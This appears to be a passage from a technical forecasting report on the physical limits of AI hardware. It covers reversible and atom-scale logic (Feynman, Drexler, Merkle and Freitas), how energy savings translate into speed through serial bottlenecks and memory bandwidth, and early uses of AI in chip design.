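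Rolandi and colleagues, two of whom work at Normal Computing, derived a lower limit on the energy such a device needs. Each run has a set-up phase, when the operator changes the springs and the beads adjust, followed by a sampling phase. The energy lost multiplied by the set-up time cannot fall below a minimum set by the temperature, the friction and how much the pattern of bead positions has to change.

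If the total time is fixed, this limit means that greater accuracy requires more energy. Increasing the share of time spent on sampling from 50% to 90% reduces the squared error by a factor of 1.8, but it leaves a fifth as much time for the set-up, so the minimum energy rises fivefold.

A device could reach this limit only if the operator already knew the answer, because the ideal way to change the springs depends on the final pattern. Rolandi and colleagues therefore designed procedures that work without this knowledge but use somewhat more energy. They also found that springs twice as stiff give the same result in half the time for the same energy, so the strongest connections engineers can build set the maximum speed.

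The limit covers only the physical process and assumes measurement uses no energy. In a real machine, digital circuits have to set the connections, read the voltages and average the samples. Whitelam estimates that each digital operation uses more than 10^8 kT. Even at one operation per sample, processing 20,000 samples would use at least 2 × 10^12 kT for each number. An analog circuit that does the averaging could avoid much of this energy use.

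### The test to apply

Forecasters should check whether the figure for any of these gains accounts for the clock, the power supply, the cooling and the lost speed before adding it to a forecast.

| Proposal | Saving | Evidence | Clock and power supply | Cooling | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge-recovery chip with on-board inductors | Up to 2.5 times | Measured | On the chip | Not needed | 850 MHz |
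| Ice River adder | 1.4 times | Measured | On the chip | Not needed | 500 MHz |
| RENESIS | 1.1 times, against its own default | Calculated | Left out | Not needed | Depends on the ramp |
| Kinetic inductors | 30 times | Simulated | Partly counted | Left out | 100 MHz for the quantum controller |
| Spin gates | 100 times, before error correction | Simulated | Small only if millions of cells share it | Counted | 172 ns per gate |

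The measured results support a gain of 0.1 to 0.4 orders of magnitude for hardware in the next few years. An estimate of what reversible silicon could eventually reach can use two to three orders of magnitude, but it should also include the proportionally larger number of chips needed to keep the same output.

That gain shrinks as ordinary CMOS improves, so multiplying it by the full improvement still available to CMOS would overstate the total. Much of the CMOS improvement comes from using less energy per signal, which leaves less to recover. With leakage and RC unchanged, the lowest adiabatic loss is proportional to the square root of the signal energy, so cutting the signal energy a hundredfold reduces the loss only tenfold. A chip that could cut its energy use by a factor of 400 through recovery at today's signal energy could then cut it by a factor of only 40.

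## Judge proposals for atom-scale computers

The most detailed designs for computers built atom by atom are projected to perform about 3 × 10^19 8-bit operations per joule. That is 6.6 orders of magnitude more than the best accelerators of 2026, and 3.5 more than the practical limit for ordinary logic. These projections come entirely from calculation and simulation, and the designs depend on manufacturing tools that engineers do not have.

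### Feynman's argument

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk given in December 1959 and published in 1960, the physicist Richard Feynman asked why computers had to fill rooms. He proposed wires 10 to 100 atoms across and circuits a few hundred nanometres across. For memory he allowed 125 atoms per bit, a cube with five atoms along each edge, so that a few drifting atoms would not destroy the information. All the world's books, which he estimated at 10^15 bits, would then fit into a speck an eighth of a millimetre wide. DNA uses fewer atoms, about 50 per bit.

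Smaller machines can be faster because no signal travels faster than light. Feynman guessed that a computer able to recognise a face, built from 1959 parts, might be the size of the Pentagon. Light takes about 1.5 microseconds to cross that building, so if every step had to wait for a signal from the far side, the machine could take fewer than 700,000 steps per second. Light crosses a circuit 300 nanometres wide in a millionth of a nanosecond. Feynman found nothing in the laws of physics to prevent computer parts from being made enormously smaller.

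In *Quantum Mechanical Computers* (1985), Feynman looked for further limits arising from quantum mechanics and the uncertainty principle, and found none apart from the size of atoms. In a Tokyo lecture that August, *The Computing Machines in the Future* (1985), he suggested that one atom could hold a bit, for example in the direction of its spin, and that three or four atoms could form a gate. He estimated that such a computer would take up 10^11 times less volume than the machines of 1985, use about 10^11 times less energy per switch and complete each step at least 10,000 times faster.

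The energy figure assumes reversible logic. Feynman put the energy of a 1985 transistor at one to ten billion kT or more, and dividing ten billion by 10^11 leaves a tenth of kT, well below Landauer's limit. His target for real machines was a more modest 80 kT per switch. A gate that dissipates that much is reliable enough, and he expected engineers to keep using such gates for a very long time, "perhaps forever". The 5-nanometre transistor discussed earlier uses about 24,000 kT per operation, about 300 times that target.

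### How much smaller transistors could get

Names such as "2-nanometre" no longer describe any main dimension of a transistor. For the generation with that name, the industry's 2022 roadmap gives gates 14 nanometres long and 45 nanometres apart, and wires 20 nanometres apart from centre to centre. The wires are about 10 nanometres wide, or 40 atoms if each atom takes up a quarter of a nanometre, as Feynman assumed.

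Transistor density gives a better measure of size because it includes the space between parts. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two large dies. A lithography machine can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, so each transistor has roughly 5,100 square nanometres, the area of a square 71 nanometres on a side.

Chipmakers have therefore already reached the sizes that Feynman proposed for logic in 1959. Their thinnest wires are within his range, and a circuit 300 nanometres square has room for about 18 transistors. His talk is not evidence that transistors still have plenty of room to shrink. Memory is still much larger than he proposed. Fast on-chip memory takes about 20,000 square nanometres per bit, while one face of the 125-atom cube he proposed for storing a bit measures about 1.6 square nanometres.

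The roadmap brings transistor gates only 1.2 times closer together by 2037. Gate length stops at 12 nanometres because shorter gates have trouble blocking current when the transistor is off. Feynman expected familiar designs to fail at some size, as ordinary propeller aircraft do near the speed of sound, and argued that engineers would then need designs suited to the new conditions.

The table compares a Rubin transistor, treated as a 71-nanometre cube, with three smaller devices. The first is a 7,694-atom transistor, described in *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025), that Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and a co-author have designed but not built. The second is a mechanical gate from a design called rod logic, described below. The third is Feynman's gate, treated as four atoms packed as densely as in silicon.

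| Target | Volume (nm³) | Shrinkage in length | In area | In volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular transistor | 46.5 | 20 times | 390 times | 7,800 times |
| Rod-logic gate | 16 | 28 times | 800 times | 23,000 times |
| Four-atom gate | 0.08 | 170 times | 27,000 times | 4.6 million times |

These factors are somewhat too high, because Rubin's 71 nanometres include wiring and empty space and the other volumes do not. By the last row, hardware could still shrink by 2.2 orders of magnitude in length, 4.4 in area and 6.7 in volume. In 1985 Feynman estimated 11 orders of magnitude in volume, so the industry has covered about 4.3 of them in four decades.

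A forecaster should not treat the volume factor as a gain in speed or efficiency. The energy needed to charge a wire falls only in proportion to the wire's length, and shortening it stops helping once thermal noise becomes a problem. At 0.7 volts and today's capacitance, a wire shorter than about 11 nanometres stores too little energy to keep errors below one in 10^15. The H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, so making its wires 22 times shorter would reach the limit of what shrinking can save at that voltage. To save more, a machine has to recover its signal energy, as both detailed designs below aim to do.

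### A permitted machine may still have no method of manufacture

Feynman's claim was about what the laws of physics allow. He told his Tokyo audience that he was speaking "in principle", not about actual manufacture, and in 1959 he said of moving atoms one by one that "in practice, it has not been done because we are too big". A machine that physics allows can still be beyond what engineers can build, because they have to make each new tool with the tools they already have.

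Feynman did suggest a route, in which an operator would use levers to control a pair of mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, then use those hands to make another pair a quarter of their size. Six rounds would bring the scale down to about 1/4,000. Each set of hands could also build ten smaller copies, to increase the number of tools. A billion lathes at the final scale would need less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. He called the programme very long and very difficult. At each stage the machinists would have to improve the accuracy of their equipment, or the errors would soon be as large as the parts. Small parts would also stick together through the weak attraction between molecules, so a nut would not fall off its bolt.

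Chipmakers did something closer to another of his suggestions and built circuits by depositing thin layers of material on top of each other. They print patterns in these layers with light, which gives them no control over individual atoms.

### Drexler's rod logic

The engineer Eric Drexler designed an atom-scale computer in much more detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). His machine computes with sliding rods of diamond-like material, each about a nanometre wide. A gate consists of two knobbed rods that cross at right angles (Freitas, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, 1999).

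1. The input either slides the first rod along or leaves it in place.
2. The clock pulls on the second rod.
3. If a knob on the first rod is in the way, the second rod stays where it is. Otherwise it moves.
4. The second rod's position is the output, and its own knobs can block other rods.

Once the machine has stored the result, the rods slide back to where they started. This clears the intermediate results without erasing them, as in Bennett's method.

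Drexler's example processor has a million gates and 10,000 one-bit registers, and fits in a cube 400 nanometres wide. Its rods switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds, its clock runs at about 1 gigahertz and the whole processor uses about 60 nanowatts. That comes to 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule.

Each gate loses about 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, or 0.003 kT, so the million gates together use only 13 nanowatts. The registers use more. A spring resets each one by pushing a small ball to the 0 side, which erases a bit and so releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. If all 10,000 registers reset every cycle, that minimum comes to 29 nanowatts, about half of the processor's power.

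Erasure also dominates when rod logic does the arithmetic of an AI chip. For the 320 gates of the simple 8-bit multiplier, losses in the rods come to 4.2 × 10^-21 joules. The ten erased bits add 2.9 × 10^-20 joules. Together they allow 3 × 10^19 multiplications per joule, close to the maximum for ten erasures. (The lower figure per instruction arises because every instruction runs the whole million-gate processor.)

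This efficiency would not come with faster steps, since the H100's clock is nearly twice as fast as the one in Drexler's design. Freitas expects mechanical computers to be slower than electronic ones of the same size, because atomic nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons. Signals in a rod travel at about the speed of sound in diamond, which he rounds to 10,000 metres per second, so a signal takes a microsecond, or a thousand cycles of Drexler's clock, to cross one centimetre.

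Cooling would also be hard. The processor's power density is about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, so a cubic centimetre packed with these processors would give off a megawatt of heat. Drexler proposes cooling them with a refrigerant that flows through branching channels at nearly the speed of sound. The 2,500 watts that an MI455X uses could run about 40 billion of the processors, which would weigh four milligrams in total.

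### Links and rotary joints

Rods that slide in a housing lose energy to friction. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) designed a mechanical computer made only of stiff bars and the hinges that connect them, so it has no sliding parts.

The basic unit is a lock, which consists of two parallelograms of hinged bars connected by a link. Each parallelogram can stand upright or lean to one side. When both are upright, either can lean, but doing so tilts the link and jams the other. A second unit, the balance, is a bar that the clock pushes at its centre. If a lock holds one end still, the other end moves.

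A gate combines locks with a balance. The input jams one lock or another, the clock pushes the balance, and the end free to move gives the output. Each bit has two output bars, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1. Merkle and colleagues show how to make every standard gate this way, along with memory and a reversible gate, so locks and balances are enough to build a general-purpose computer.

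In the molecular version, the bars would be stiff carbon tubes and each hinge would turn on single chemical bonds. The predicted loss is 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per joint at 100 megahertz, and a lock would lose about ten times that. Even at ten locks per gate, the 320 gates of the multiplier would lose less than 10^-22 joules to friction. The ten erased bits would release 370 times as much, so the efficiency is again about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

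| | Rod logic | Links and joints |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16 nm³ per gate | 6,000 nm³ for part of a gate |
| Clock | 1 GHz | 100 MHz |
| Energy lost per operation | 0.003 kT per gate | 0.000006 kT per lock |
| Source of the energy figure | Calculation from models of rods and springs | Simulated friction of one joint, scaled up |
| Measurements on a molecular gate | None | None |

The second design saves less space than its molecular components might suggest. Part of one gate contains 120,695 atoms and measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. This part covers about a sixth of the area of a single Rubin transistor when seen from above, and a whole gate needs several such parts.

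The friction figure also leaves out losses in the machine that drives the gates. Merkle and colleagues assume that half of a lock's mass swings back and forth by 10 nanometres, reaching about 6 metres per second, which gives the moving parts about 4.3 kT of kinetic energy. To keep the total loss near the friction figure, the clock has to recover all but about a millionth of that energy in each operation. The superconducting power supply that DeBenedictis simulated recovered 29/30 of its energy. If a mechanical clock did no better, each lock would lose about 0.14 kT per operation, about 25,000 times the energy lost to friction in its joints. The multiplier would then perform about 5 × 10^17 operations per joule, which is still 50 times the practical limit for ordinary logic but far less than the headline figure.

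Engineers could test the logic without any molecular parts. Merkle and colleagues calculate that standard methods for making microscopic machines could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a piece of silicon 2.8 centimetres square, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. Such a device would show that the gates work together but would not test the friction of a molecular hinge.

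### Objections to the designs

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C60. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that no machine could assemble arbitrary structures atom by atom. To control a reaction, it would have to guide every atom near the reaction site, and there would be no room for enough "fingers" because they are also made of atoms. He added that an atom would often stick to the finger instead of going where the operator wanted it.

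Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already make precise products by holding reactive molecules in the right position while they react through ordinary chemistry. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as silicon or steel. Drexler's machines would instead press reactive molecules against a workpiece in a vacuum, and Smalley doubted that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the intended reaction.

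Smalley was wrong if he meant that a machine can never place and bond single atoms, because microscope tips have done it. But those experiments used a few well-chosen reactions on flat crystal surfaces. Building a rod or a hinge would take a set of reliable reactions that work on edges, corners and curved surfaces. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly concluded that theorists could calculate how such manufacturing might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict the reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies it would achieve.

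Thermal motion is less of a problem than it may seem, at least for a single joint. By Merkle and colleagues' calculation, one molecular hinge resists sideways movement with a stiffness of 13 newtons per metre. At room temperature it would therefore wobble by about 0.018 nanometres, less than a tenth of an atom's width. Pushing it out of place by 0.15 nanometres takes 35 kT, so noise would do this only about once in 10^15 attempts. Feynman made the same kind of estimate for 80 kT switches and found that a billion of them could run for 30 years without an error. (He gave the chance of one wrong switch as 10^-43. It is nearer 10^-35, but his conclusion holds.)

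A long chain of flexible parts wobbles more than a single hinge. Designers can compensate with thicker bars, longer movements and slower clocks, and a large, slow version would almost certainly work. But a version with enough margin for the wobble might no longer be better than a transistor.

The friction estimate is also uncertain. The simulations modelled a single rotor in its housing, and Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring rotors could affect each other and that the attached bars could change the drag. Even if friction were 100 times their estimate, erasure would still release more heat, so the result would not change much.

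Manufacturing errors are a more serious difficulty. Drexler's processor weighs about 10^-16 kilograms, as much as five billion carbon atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that his simplest proposed assembler, a machine of about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, could tolerate one error in 10^8 operations. If each operation places one atom, a processor made to that standard would contain about 50 errors. *Nanosystems* anticipates one error in 10^15 operations for mature assemblers, so only one processor in 200,000 would contain an error.

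Speed is the other difficulty. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a tool placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. The same tool would need nearly seven million years to build the four milligrams of processors that could replace one accelerator. Atom-scale manufacturing would therefore need vast numbers of tools working in parallel, and the first tools would have to build the rest. Drexler planned backwards from that goal, through simpler diamond-like systems and then softer machines working in liquid, to a first stage that chemists might reach from existing methods.

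### What laboratories have built

Researchers have moved single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Several groups have since made working computer parts at this scale.

- **Counting.** In 1996 an IBM group in Zurich pushed C60 molecules along steps in a copper surface like beads on an abacus. It worked at room temperature, but the microscope had to move each bead.
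- **Logic.** In 2002 IBM researchers lined up carbon monoxide molecules so that they toppled one another like dominoes. One of these circuits sorted three input bits in an area of 12 by 17 nanometres, a twenty-fifth of the area of one Rubin transistor. It ran only once, near absolute zero, and then the operator had to reset every molecule.
- **A transistor.** In 2012 a group at the University of New South Wales made a transistor around a single phosphorus atom, which they had placed in silicon to within one atomic spacing. The wires leading to it were much larger, and it also worked only near absolute zero.
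- **Memory.** In 2016 researchers in Delft stored a kilobyte in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper. Each bit took up 1.3 square nanometres, slightly less than a face of Feynman's cube. The memory had to stay at 77 kelvin, and writing eight characters took minutes.

In 2018, a University of Alberta group reported a smaller gate, covering less than 30 square nanometres, which it made by removing single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. The gate's output depended on where a few electrons settled, so no atoms had to move, but the group tested it at about 4 kelvin.

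These results support Feynman's claim about size, but they do not test the energy figures for mechanical logic, because in every case the microscope or refrigerator used far more energy than the device.

Drexler's approach depends on mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. The clearest demonstrations come from two experiments in Osaka. In 2003, researchers used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, with no voltage or chemical treatment. In 2008, a related group wrote the letters "Si" at room temperature by swapping 12 atoms between tip and surface, which took about an hour and a half. At that rate, placing the five billion atoms of one rod-logic processor would take about 70,000 years. Both experiments changed only the top layer of a crystal and did not build a three-dimensional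 part.

Processors made from two-dimensional materials are much further along, but they are not atomically precise. In 2025 a team at Fudan University described a 32-bit processor with about 5,900 transistors, whose channels are sheets of molybdenum disulphide three atoms thick. Its clock ran at about a kilohertz, a millionth of the speed of an ordinary chip. The same year, a Penn State team built a simpler computer from two such materials and ran it at up to 25 kilohertz. The sheets are thin in only one direction, and the Fudan transistors are micrometres long, far larger than those on a commercial chip. Thin channels could help the transistors that replace silicon ones switch off properly at gate lengths below 12 nanometres, so two-dimensional materials belong with the improvements to conventional chips.

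A forecast for the next few years should therefore assume no gain from atom-scale logic. An estimate of the eventual limit can use 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, as long as it notes that no one has measured the losses or shown how to make the parts. That figure already assumes the machine recovers its signal energy, so multiplying it by the gain from reversible silicon would count the same saving twice.

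## Convert energy savings into speed

A thousandfold saving in energy lets hardware do a thousand times as much computing with the same power supply, but it speeds up a single chain of dependent steps much less. A machine that does one step at a time on a fixed power supply would run 10 to 32 times as fast at best, and a language model whose speed is limited by memory access might not run any faster.

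### Removing the heat

The maximum number of operations per second that a square centimetre of chip can perform is the watts its cooling can remove times the operations per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin gives off 2,300 watts from two dies of about 8.6 square centimetres each, or 134 watts per square centimetre. At 7.6 × 10^12 eight-bit operations per joule, that is 1.0 × 10^15 operations per second per square centimetre.

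With a thousandfold saving, the same cooling would allow 10^18. But if nothing else about the chip changed, it would run at the same speed on 2.3 watts. To use the allowance, engineers have to fit a thousand times as much switching into each square centimetre, with a faster clock, smaller transistors or more layers. A thousand stacked layers would produce only as much heat as one layer does now, though each layer would take just as long to complete a step.

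*Engines of Parsimony* (Hannah Earley of Vaire, 2020) worked out how the total rate of computing grows with a machine's size. All the heat has to leave through the surface that encloses the machine, and fins or channels don't get around this because their heat must still cross that surface. An ordinary computer releases a fixed minimum of heat per operation, so its total rate can grow only with its surface area, A. In a large enough machine, most of the interior would have to be idle or serve as storage.

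A reversible machine does better because its parts lose less energy per step when they run slowly.

1. If each part runs at a rate r, it loses energy in proportion to r on every step, and so gives off heat in proportion to r².
2. A machine of volume V then gives off heat in proportion to Vr², which cannot exceed what its surface can pass.
3. The highest rate for each part is therefore proportional to √(A/V), and the total for the machine to √(AV).

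Earley proved that no machine at a finite temperature can scale better than this. The table shows the effect of making a machine ten times as wide.

| Machine | Total rate grows with | Gain in total rate | Rate per unit of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A | 100 times | Falls to 10% |
| Reversible | √(AV) | 316 times | Falls to 32% |
| Reversible with no losses at all | V | 1,000 times | Unchanged |

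The larger reversible machine does more work in total, but each of its parts runs at a third of the speed, so it is slower on a single chain of steps.

### Signal delay

Light travels 15 centimetres during one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, several times the width of a chip. If the clock ran a thousand times faster, light would travel 0.15 millimetres per tick. At Rubin's density, a square of that width holds about 4 million of the chip's 336 billion transistors. Signals in real wires travel more slowly than light.

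Designers can let a signal take many ticks to cross the chip. This does no harm if the chip has other work in the meantime, but a step that needs a result from the far side still has to wait. Lloyd reached the same conclusion at the physical limit, where compact computers suit serial work and spread-out ones suit parallel work.

The speed of light does not yet cause most of the delay between chips. Tom's Hardware gives a delay of 350 nanoseconds between neighbouring chips in one of NVIDIA's fastest systems, described below. Light would travel about 100 metres in that time, so nearly all the delay comes from the circuits that send and receive the data, and better engineering could reduce it.

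### Why clocks stopped getting faster

While Dennard scaling lasted, each new generation of chips could run faster without getting hotter. When engineers made every part of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, its capacitance (C) and voltage (V) each fell by a factor of 1.4, so the energy per switch, which is proportional to CV², fell by a factor of 2.8. The clock could run 1.4 times faster with each transistor still using half as much power as before, and twice as many transistors fitted into the same area.

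In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling. The same shrinkage then cut the energy per switch only 1.4-fold, and a faster clock would have doubled the heat per square centimetre with every generation. Consumer processors have stayed at around 3 to 4 gigahertz. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that the speed of a single chain of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s, doubling every 20 months, but by only 3% a year by 2018, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years.

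Lower energy per switch would not be enough to restart this trend. If voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock frequency, switching power grows with the cube of the frequency. A thousandfold saving then allows a clock only ten times faster at the same power, and the voltage would have to rise from 0.7 to 7 volts, far more than such small transistors can withstand. Many of the savings, such as those from lower voltages and adiabatic switching, also depend on running slowly. Quantum speed limits are still far too high to constrain the clock.

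### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law gives the speedup from parallel hardware when part of a job has to run in sequence. If that part takes a fraction s of the original running time and n processors share the rest, the job runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast.

| Serial share | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Unlimited processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
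| 1% | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 91 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

The same formula applies when hardware speeds up one part of a job n-fold and leaves the rest unchanged. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster after moving to faster chips. If those chips generated tokens ten times faster, about 9% of the original time went to other work, such as running programs or fetching files. Even infinitely fast token generation would then make the model finish the tasks only about 11 times faster.

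Software can sometimes remove the dependence. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. With seven predictions, a pass can yield up to eight tokens. OpenAI expects the method to make its own chip respond three to five times faster.

### The energy needed to hurry

A step that has to finish sooner also loses more energy. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finite-time version of Landauer's limit, in which erasing a bit in time τ takes an energy of at least kT ln 2 + a/τ, where the constant a depends on the hardware.

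Suppose a job of N operations has a fixed deadline. A serial computer has to do each operation in 1/N of the time, so the energy per operation grows with N. An ideal parallel computer adds processors instead, and its energy per operation stays the same.

A serial computer doing f operations per second loses about af of energy on each one, so it uses power af², and its speed on a fixed power supply P is √(P/a). If better hardware reduces a by a factor of 1,000, the serial computer becomes √1,000, or about 32, times faster. The parallel computer can do 1,000 times as much work before the deadline, as long as kT ln 2 remains a small part of its energy use.

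Even a small serial share weakens the parallel computer's advantage, because the machine has to run that share quickly to meet the deadline. For a job of ten billion operations that is 1% serial, Konopik and colleagues' formula gives a speed-related energy loss per operation about a million times higher than for a fully parallel job. Coordinating the processors also takes extra operations, but for large jobs the parallel machine keeps its advantage if this overhead grows more slowly than the number of processors to the power of 1.5.

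Reversible logic removes the kT ln 2 term but not the a/τ term, so it hardly helps a serial computer with a fast clock. The extra steps it needs also lose more energy under a deadline. Thumann and Soloveichik point out that the best schedule spreads its steps over all the time available. Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the time for each, and if the loss per step is proportional to 1/τ, the total loss quadruples.

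The square-root rule fits the best possible devices better than it fits present chips. Konopik and colleagues estimate the value of *a* for electronics from the energy use of an Intel processor at about 1 gigahertz, and calculate that the same technology could come within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit if each operation took a second. But ordinary logic loses its signal energy at any speed, so slowing it down would not bring it nearly that close. Their ideal parallel computer also needs a separate processor for every operation in the job, and each one has to be bought, connected and powered.

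### Waiting for memory

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running AI models, shows how memory can limit speed. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it performs 13.4 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second and reads 15.4 terabytes per second from its off-chip memory. If it runs a model with 200 gigabytes of weights for one user and needs all of them for every token, reading them from that memory takes about 13 milliseconds per token.

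- Reading the weights takes 200/15,400 of a second, or 13 milliseconds.
- At 4 bits each, there are 400 billion weights. One multiplication and one addition for each takes 0.06 milliseconds.

The chip can therefore generate about 77 tokens per second. Arithmetic a thousand times faster would save at most 0.06 milliseconds of the 13 needed per token, and nothing if the chip already calculates while it reads.

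Spreading the weights over many chips helps because all the chips can read at once. A group of 128 Jalapeños has a combined bandwidth of about 2 petabytes per second, enough to read the 200 gigabytes nearly 10,000 times a second. OpenAI says bandwidth alone would limit each user to 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, which implies reading one or two terabytes per token. It acknowledges that the real system is well below that limit. Processors also wait for data to travel between chips, compete for access to memory and pause to synchronise.

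OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 700 tokens per second for one user running the 670-billion-parameter model DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño, compared with 169 on NVIDIA's GB300. Shan, Xie and Nanos watched the tests in OpenAI's lab. In *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), they consider NVIDIA's Rubin a fairer comparison than the GB300 because Rubin and Jalapeño use the same generation of memory.

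### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some designers avoid the wait by storing the weights beside the arithmetic circuits. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. According to Chieng (2026), *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes 59 wafers. Each wafer holds one or two of the model's layers and passes its results to the next wafer.

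Cerebras runs models of this size at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more. Each transfer between wafers takes about 2 microseconds, so the 59 transfers needed for each token take about 118 microseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, these transfers would limit the system to about 8,500 passes through the model per second.

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX spreads its memory over 256 smaller chips, which together hold 128 gigabytes and can read all of it about 300,000 times a second. In a test described in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it produced 3,431 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model, and NVIDIA demonstrated 10,996. The next-fastest public service reached 870, but it shared its hardware among customers, while the Groq system handled one request at a time. Memory bandwidth no longer limits such a machine. Most of the remaining time probably goes to passing results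 between chips and waiting for one layer to finish before the next starts.

The Canadian startup Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the circuit. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by its founder Bajic, reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. To match that, an ordinary chip would have to read 51 terabytes per second even at three bits per weight, which is more than twice Rubin's bandwidth. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives 594 tokens per second for NVIDIA's B200 on the same model, and The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for Cerebras.

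| Hardware | Location of the weights | Model | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | Off-chip memory | Llama 3.1 8B | 594 |
| Cerebras | On-chip memory | Llama 3.1 8B | About 2,000 |
| Taalas HC1 | Built into the circuit | Llama 3.1 8B | About 17,000 |
| Groq 3 LPX | On-chip memory | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | Off-chip memory | DeepSeek R1 670B | 169 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Off-chip memory | DeepSeek R1 670B | 700 |
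| Cerebras | On-chip memory | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 750 |

Only rows with the same model are comparable. On Llama, specialisation gave a 29-fold gain over the B200, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, without better transistors. Zuhair reports in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon* that Taalas's chip uses a 6-nanometre process, which is several years old.

In exchange for that gain, the chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B and small adjustments to it. A different model needs a new chip, which Taalas says takes two months. Storing some weights in only three bits also made the model's answers somewhat worse. One chip of 815 square millimetres holds 8 billion parameters, so a model with 3 trillion would need about 375 chips at the same density, which would bring back the delays between chips. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and planned to combine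 its technology with AMD's own accelerators.

### One fast AI or many copies

An operator can use the same hardware to run one AI model faster or to run more copies of it. Copies can share the weights, but each needs its own record of its conversation, so memory limits how many can run at once.

OpenAI's tests show how much energy speed can require. Running DeepSeek R1 for many users at once, the GB300 handled up to 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt, counting tokens both read and written. At its top speed of 169 tokens per second for each user, that figure fell to 118, about a hundredth as much. Jalapeño handled 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt at the same speed, compared with 19,641 at its most efficient. A better design can thus greatly reduce the energy needed for speed without a comparable gain in peak efficiency.

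Operators have also begun to divide each request between two kinds of machine. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a system in which NVIDIA's GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras's wafers generate the answer.

The difference between running an AI faster and running more copies of it matters most for long chains of reasoning. An AI writing a million tokens in sequence needs 99 minutes at 169 tokens per second, 24 minutes at 700 and one minute at 17,000. With a thousandfold energy saving and enough chips, an operator could run a thousand copies on the power that one uses now, but if the chips ran no faster, each copy would still take 99 minutes.

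## Measure what AI design has gained so far

AI systems have made circuits in commercial chips about 10 to 15% smaller or better, a gain of 0.05 to 0.07 orders of magnitude. The largest gain for a complete processor, in simulation, is a factor of 4.59, or 0.66 orders. Conventional silicon could still improve by a factor of about 200, or 2.3 orders.

### The stages of chip design

Designing and making a chip involves five kinds of work. AI systems now take part in the first four.

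1. **Architecture.** Designers choose the instructions a chip will accept, the number of arithmetic units and the size of the memories.
2. **Circuit description.** Engineers write code, often in a language called Verilog, that specifies what each register (a store for a few bits) will hold after every clock tick. Synthesis software turns this code into standard cells, which are ready-made gates from the chip factory's library.
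3. **Layout.** Software places the cells and memories on the chip and routes the wires between them.
4. **Verification.** Engineers check that the circuits do what the specification requires and that every signal arrives in time. This work continues alongside the other stages.
5. **Manufacture.** At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to the factory. Engineers can measure the chip's real speed and power only when the first samples come back.

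A gain at one stage of chip design can shrink at the next. Leiphone's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a Chinese trade report, gives the example of two adders that never work at the same time. Merging them saves gates, so the synthesis software reports a smaller circuit. But some data then has to travel further and pass through extra switches to reach the shared adder, and the longer wires may cancel the saving.

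### Layout and the AlphaChip dispute

AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, uses a neural network to place a chip's large memory blocks one at a time. The network receives a score for each finished layout, based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires, and learns to improve that score. The researchers reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who needed months.

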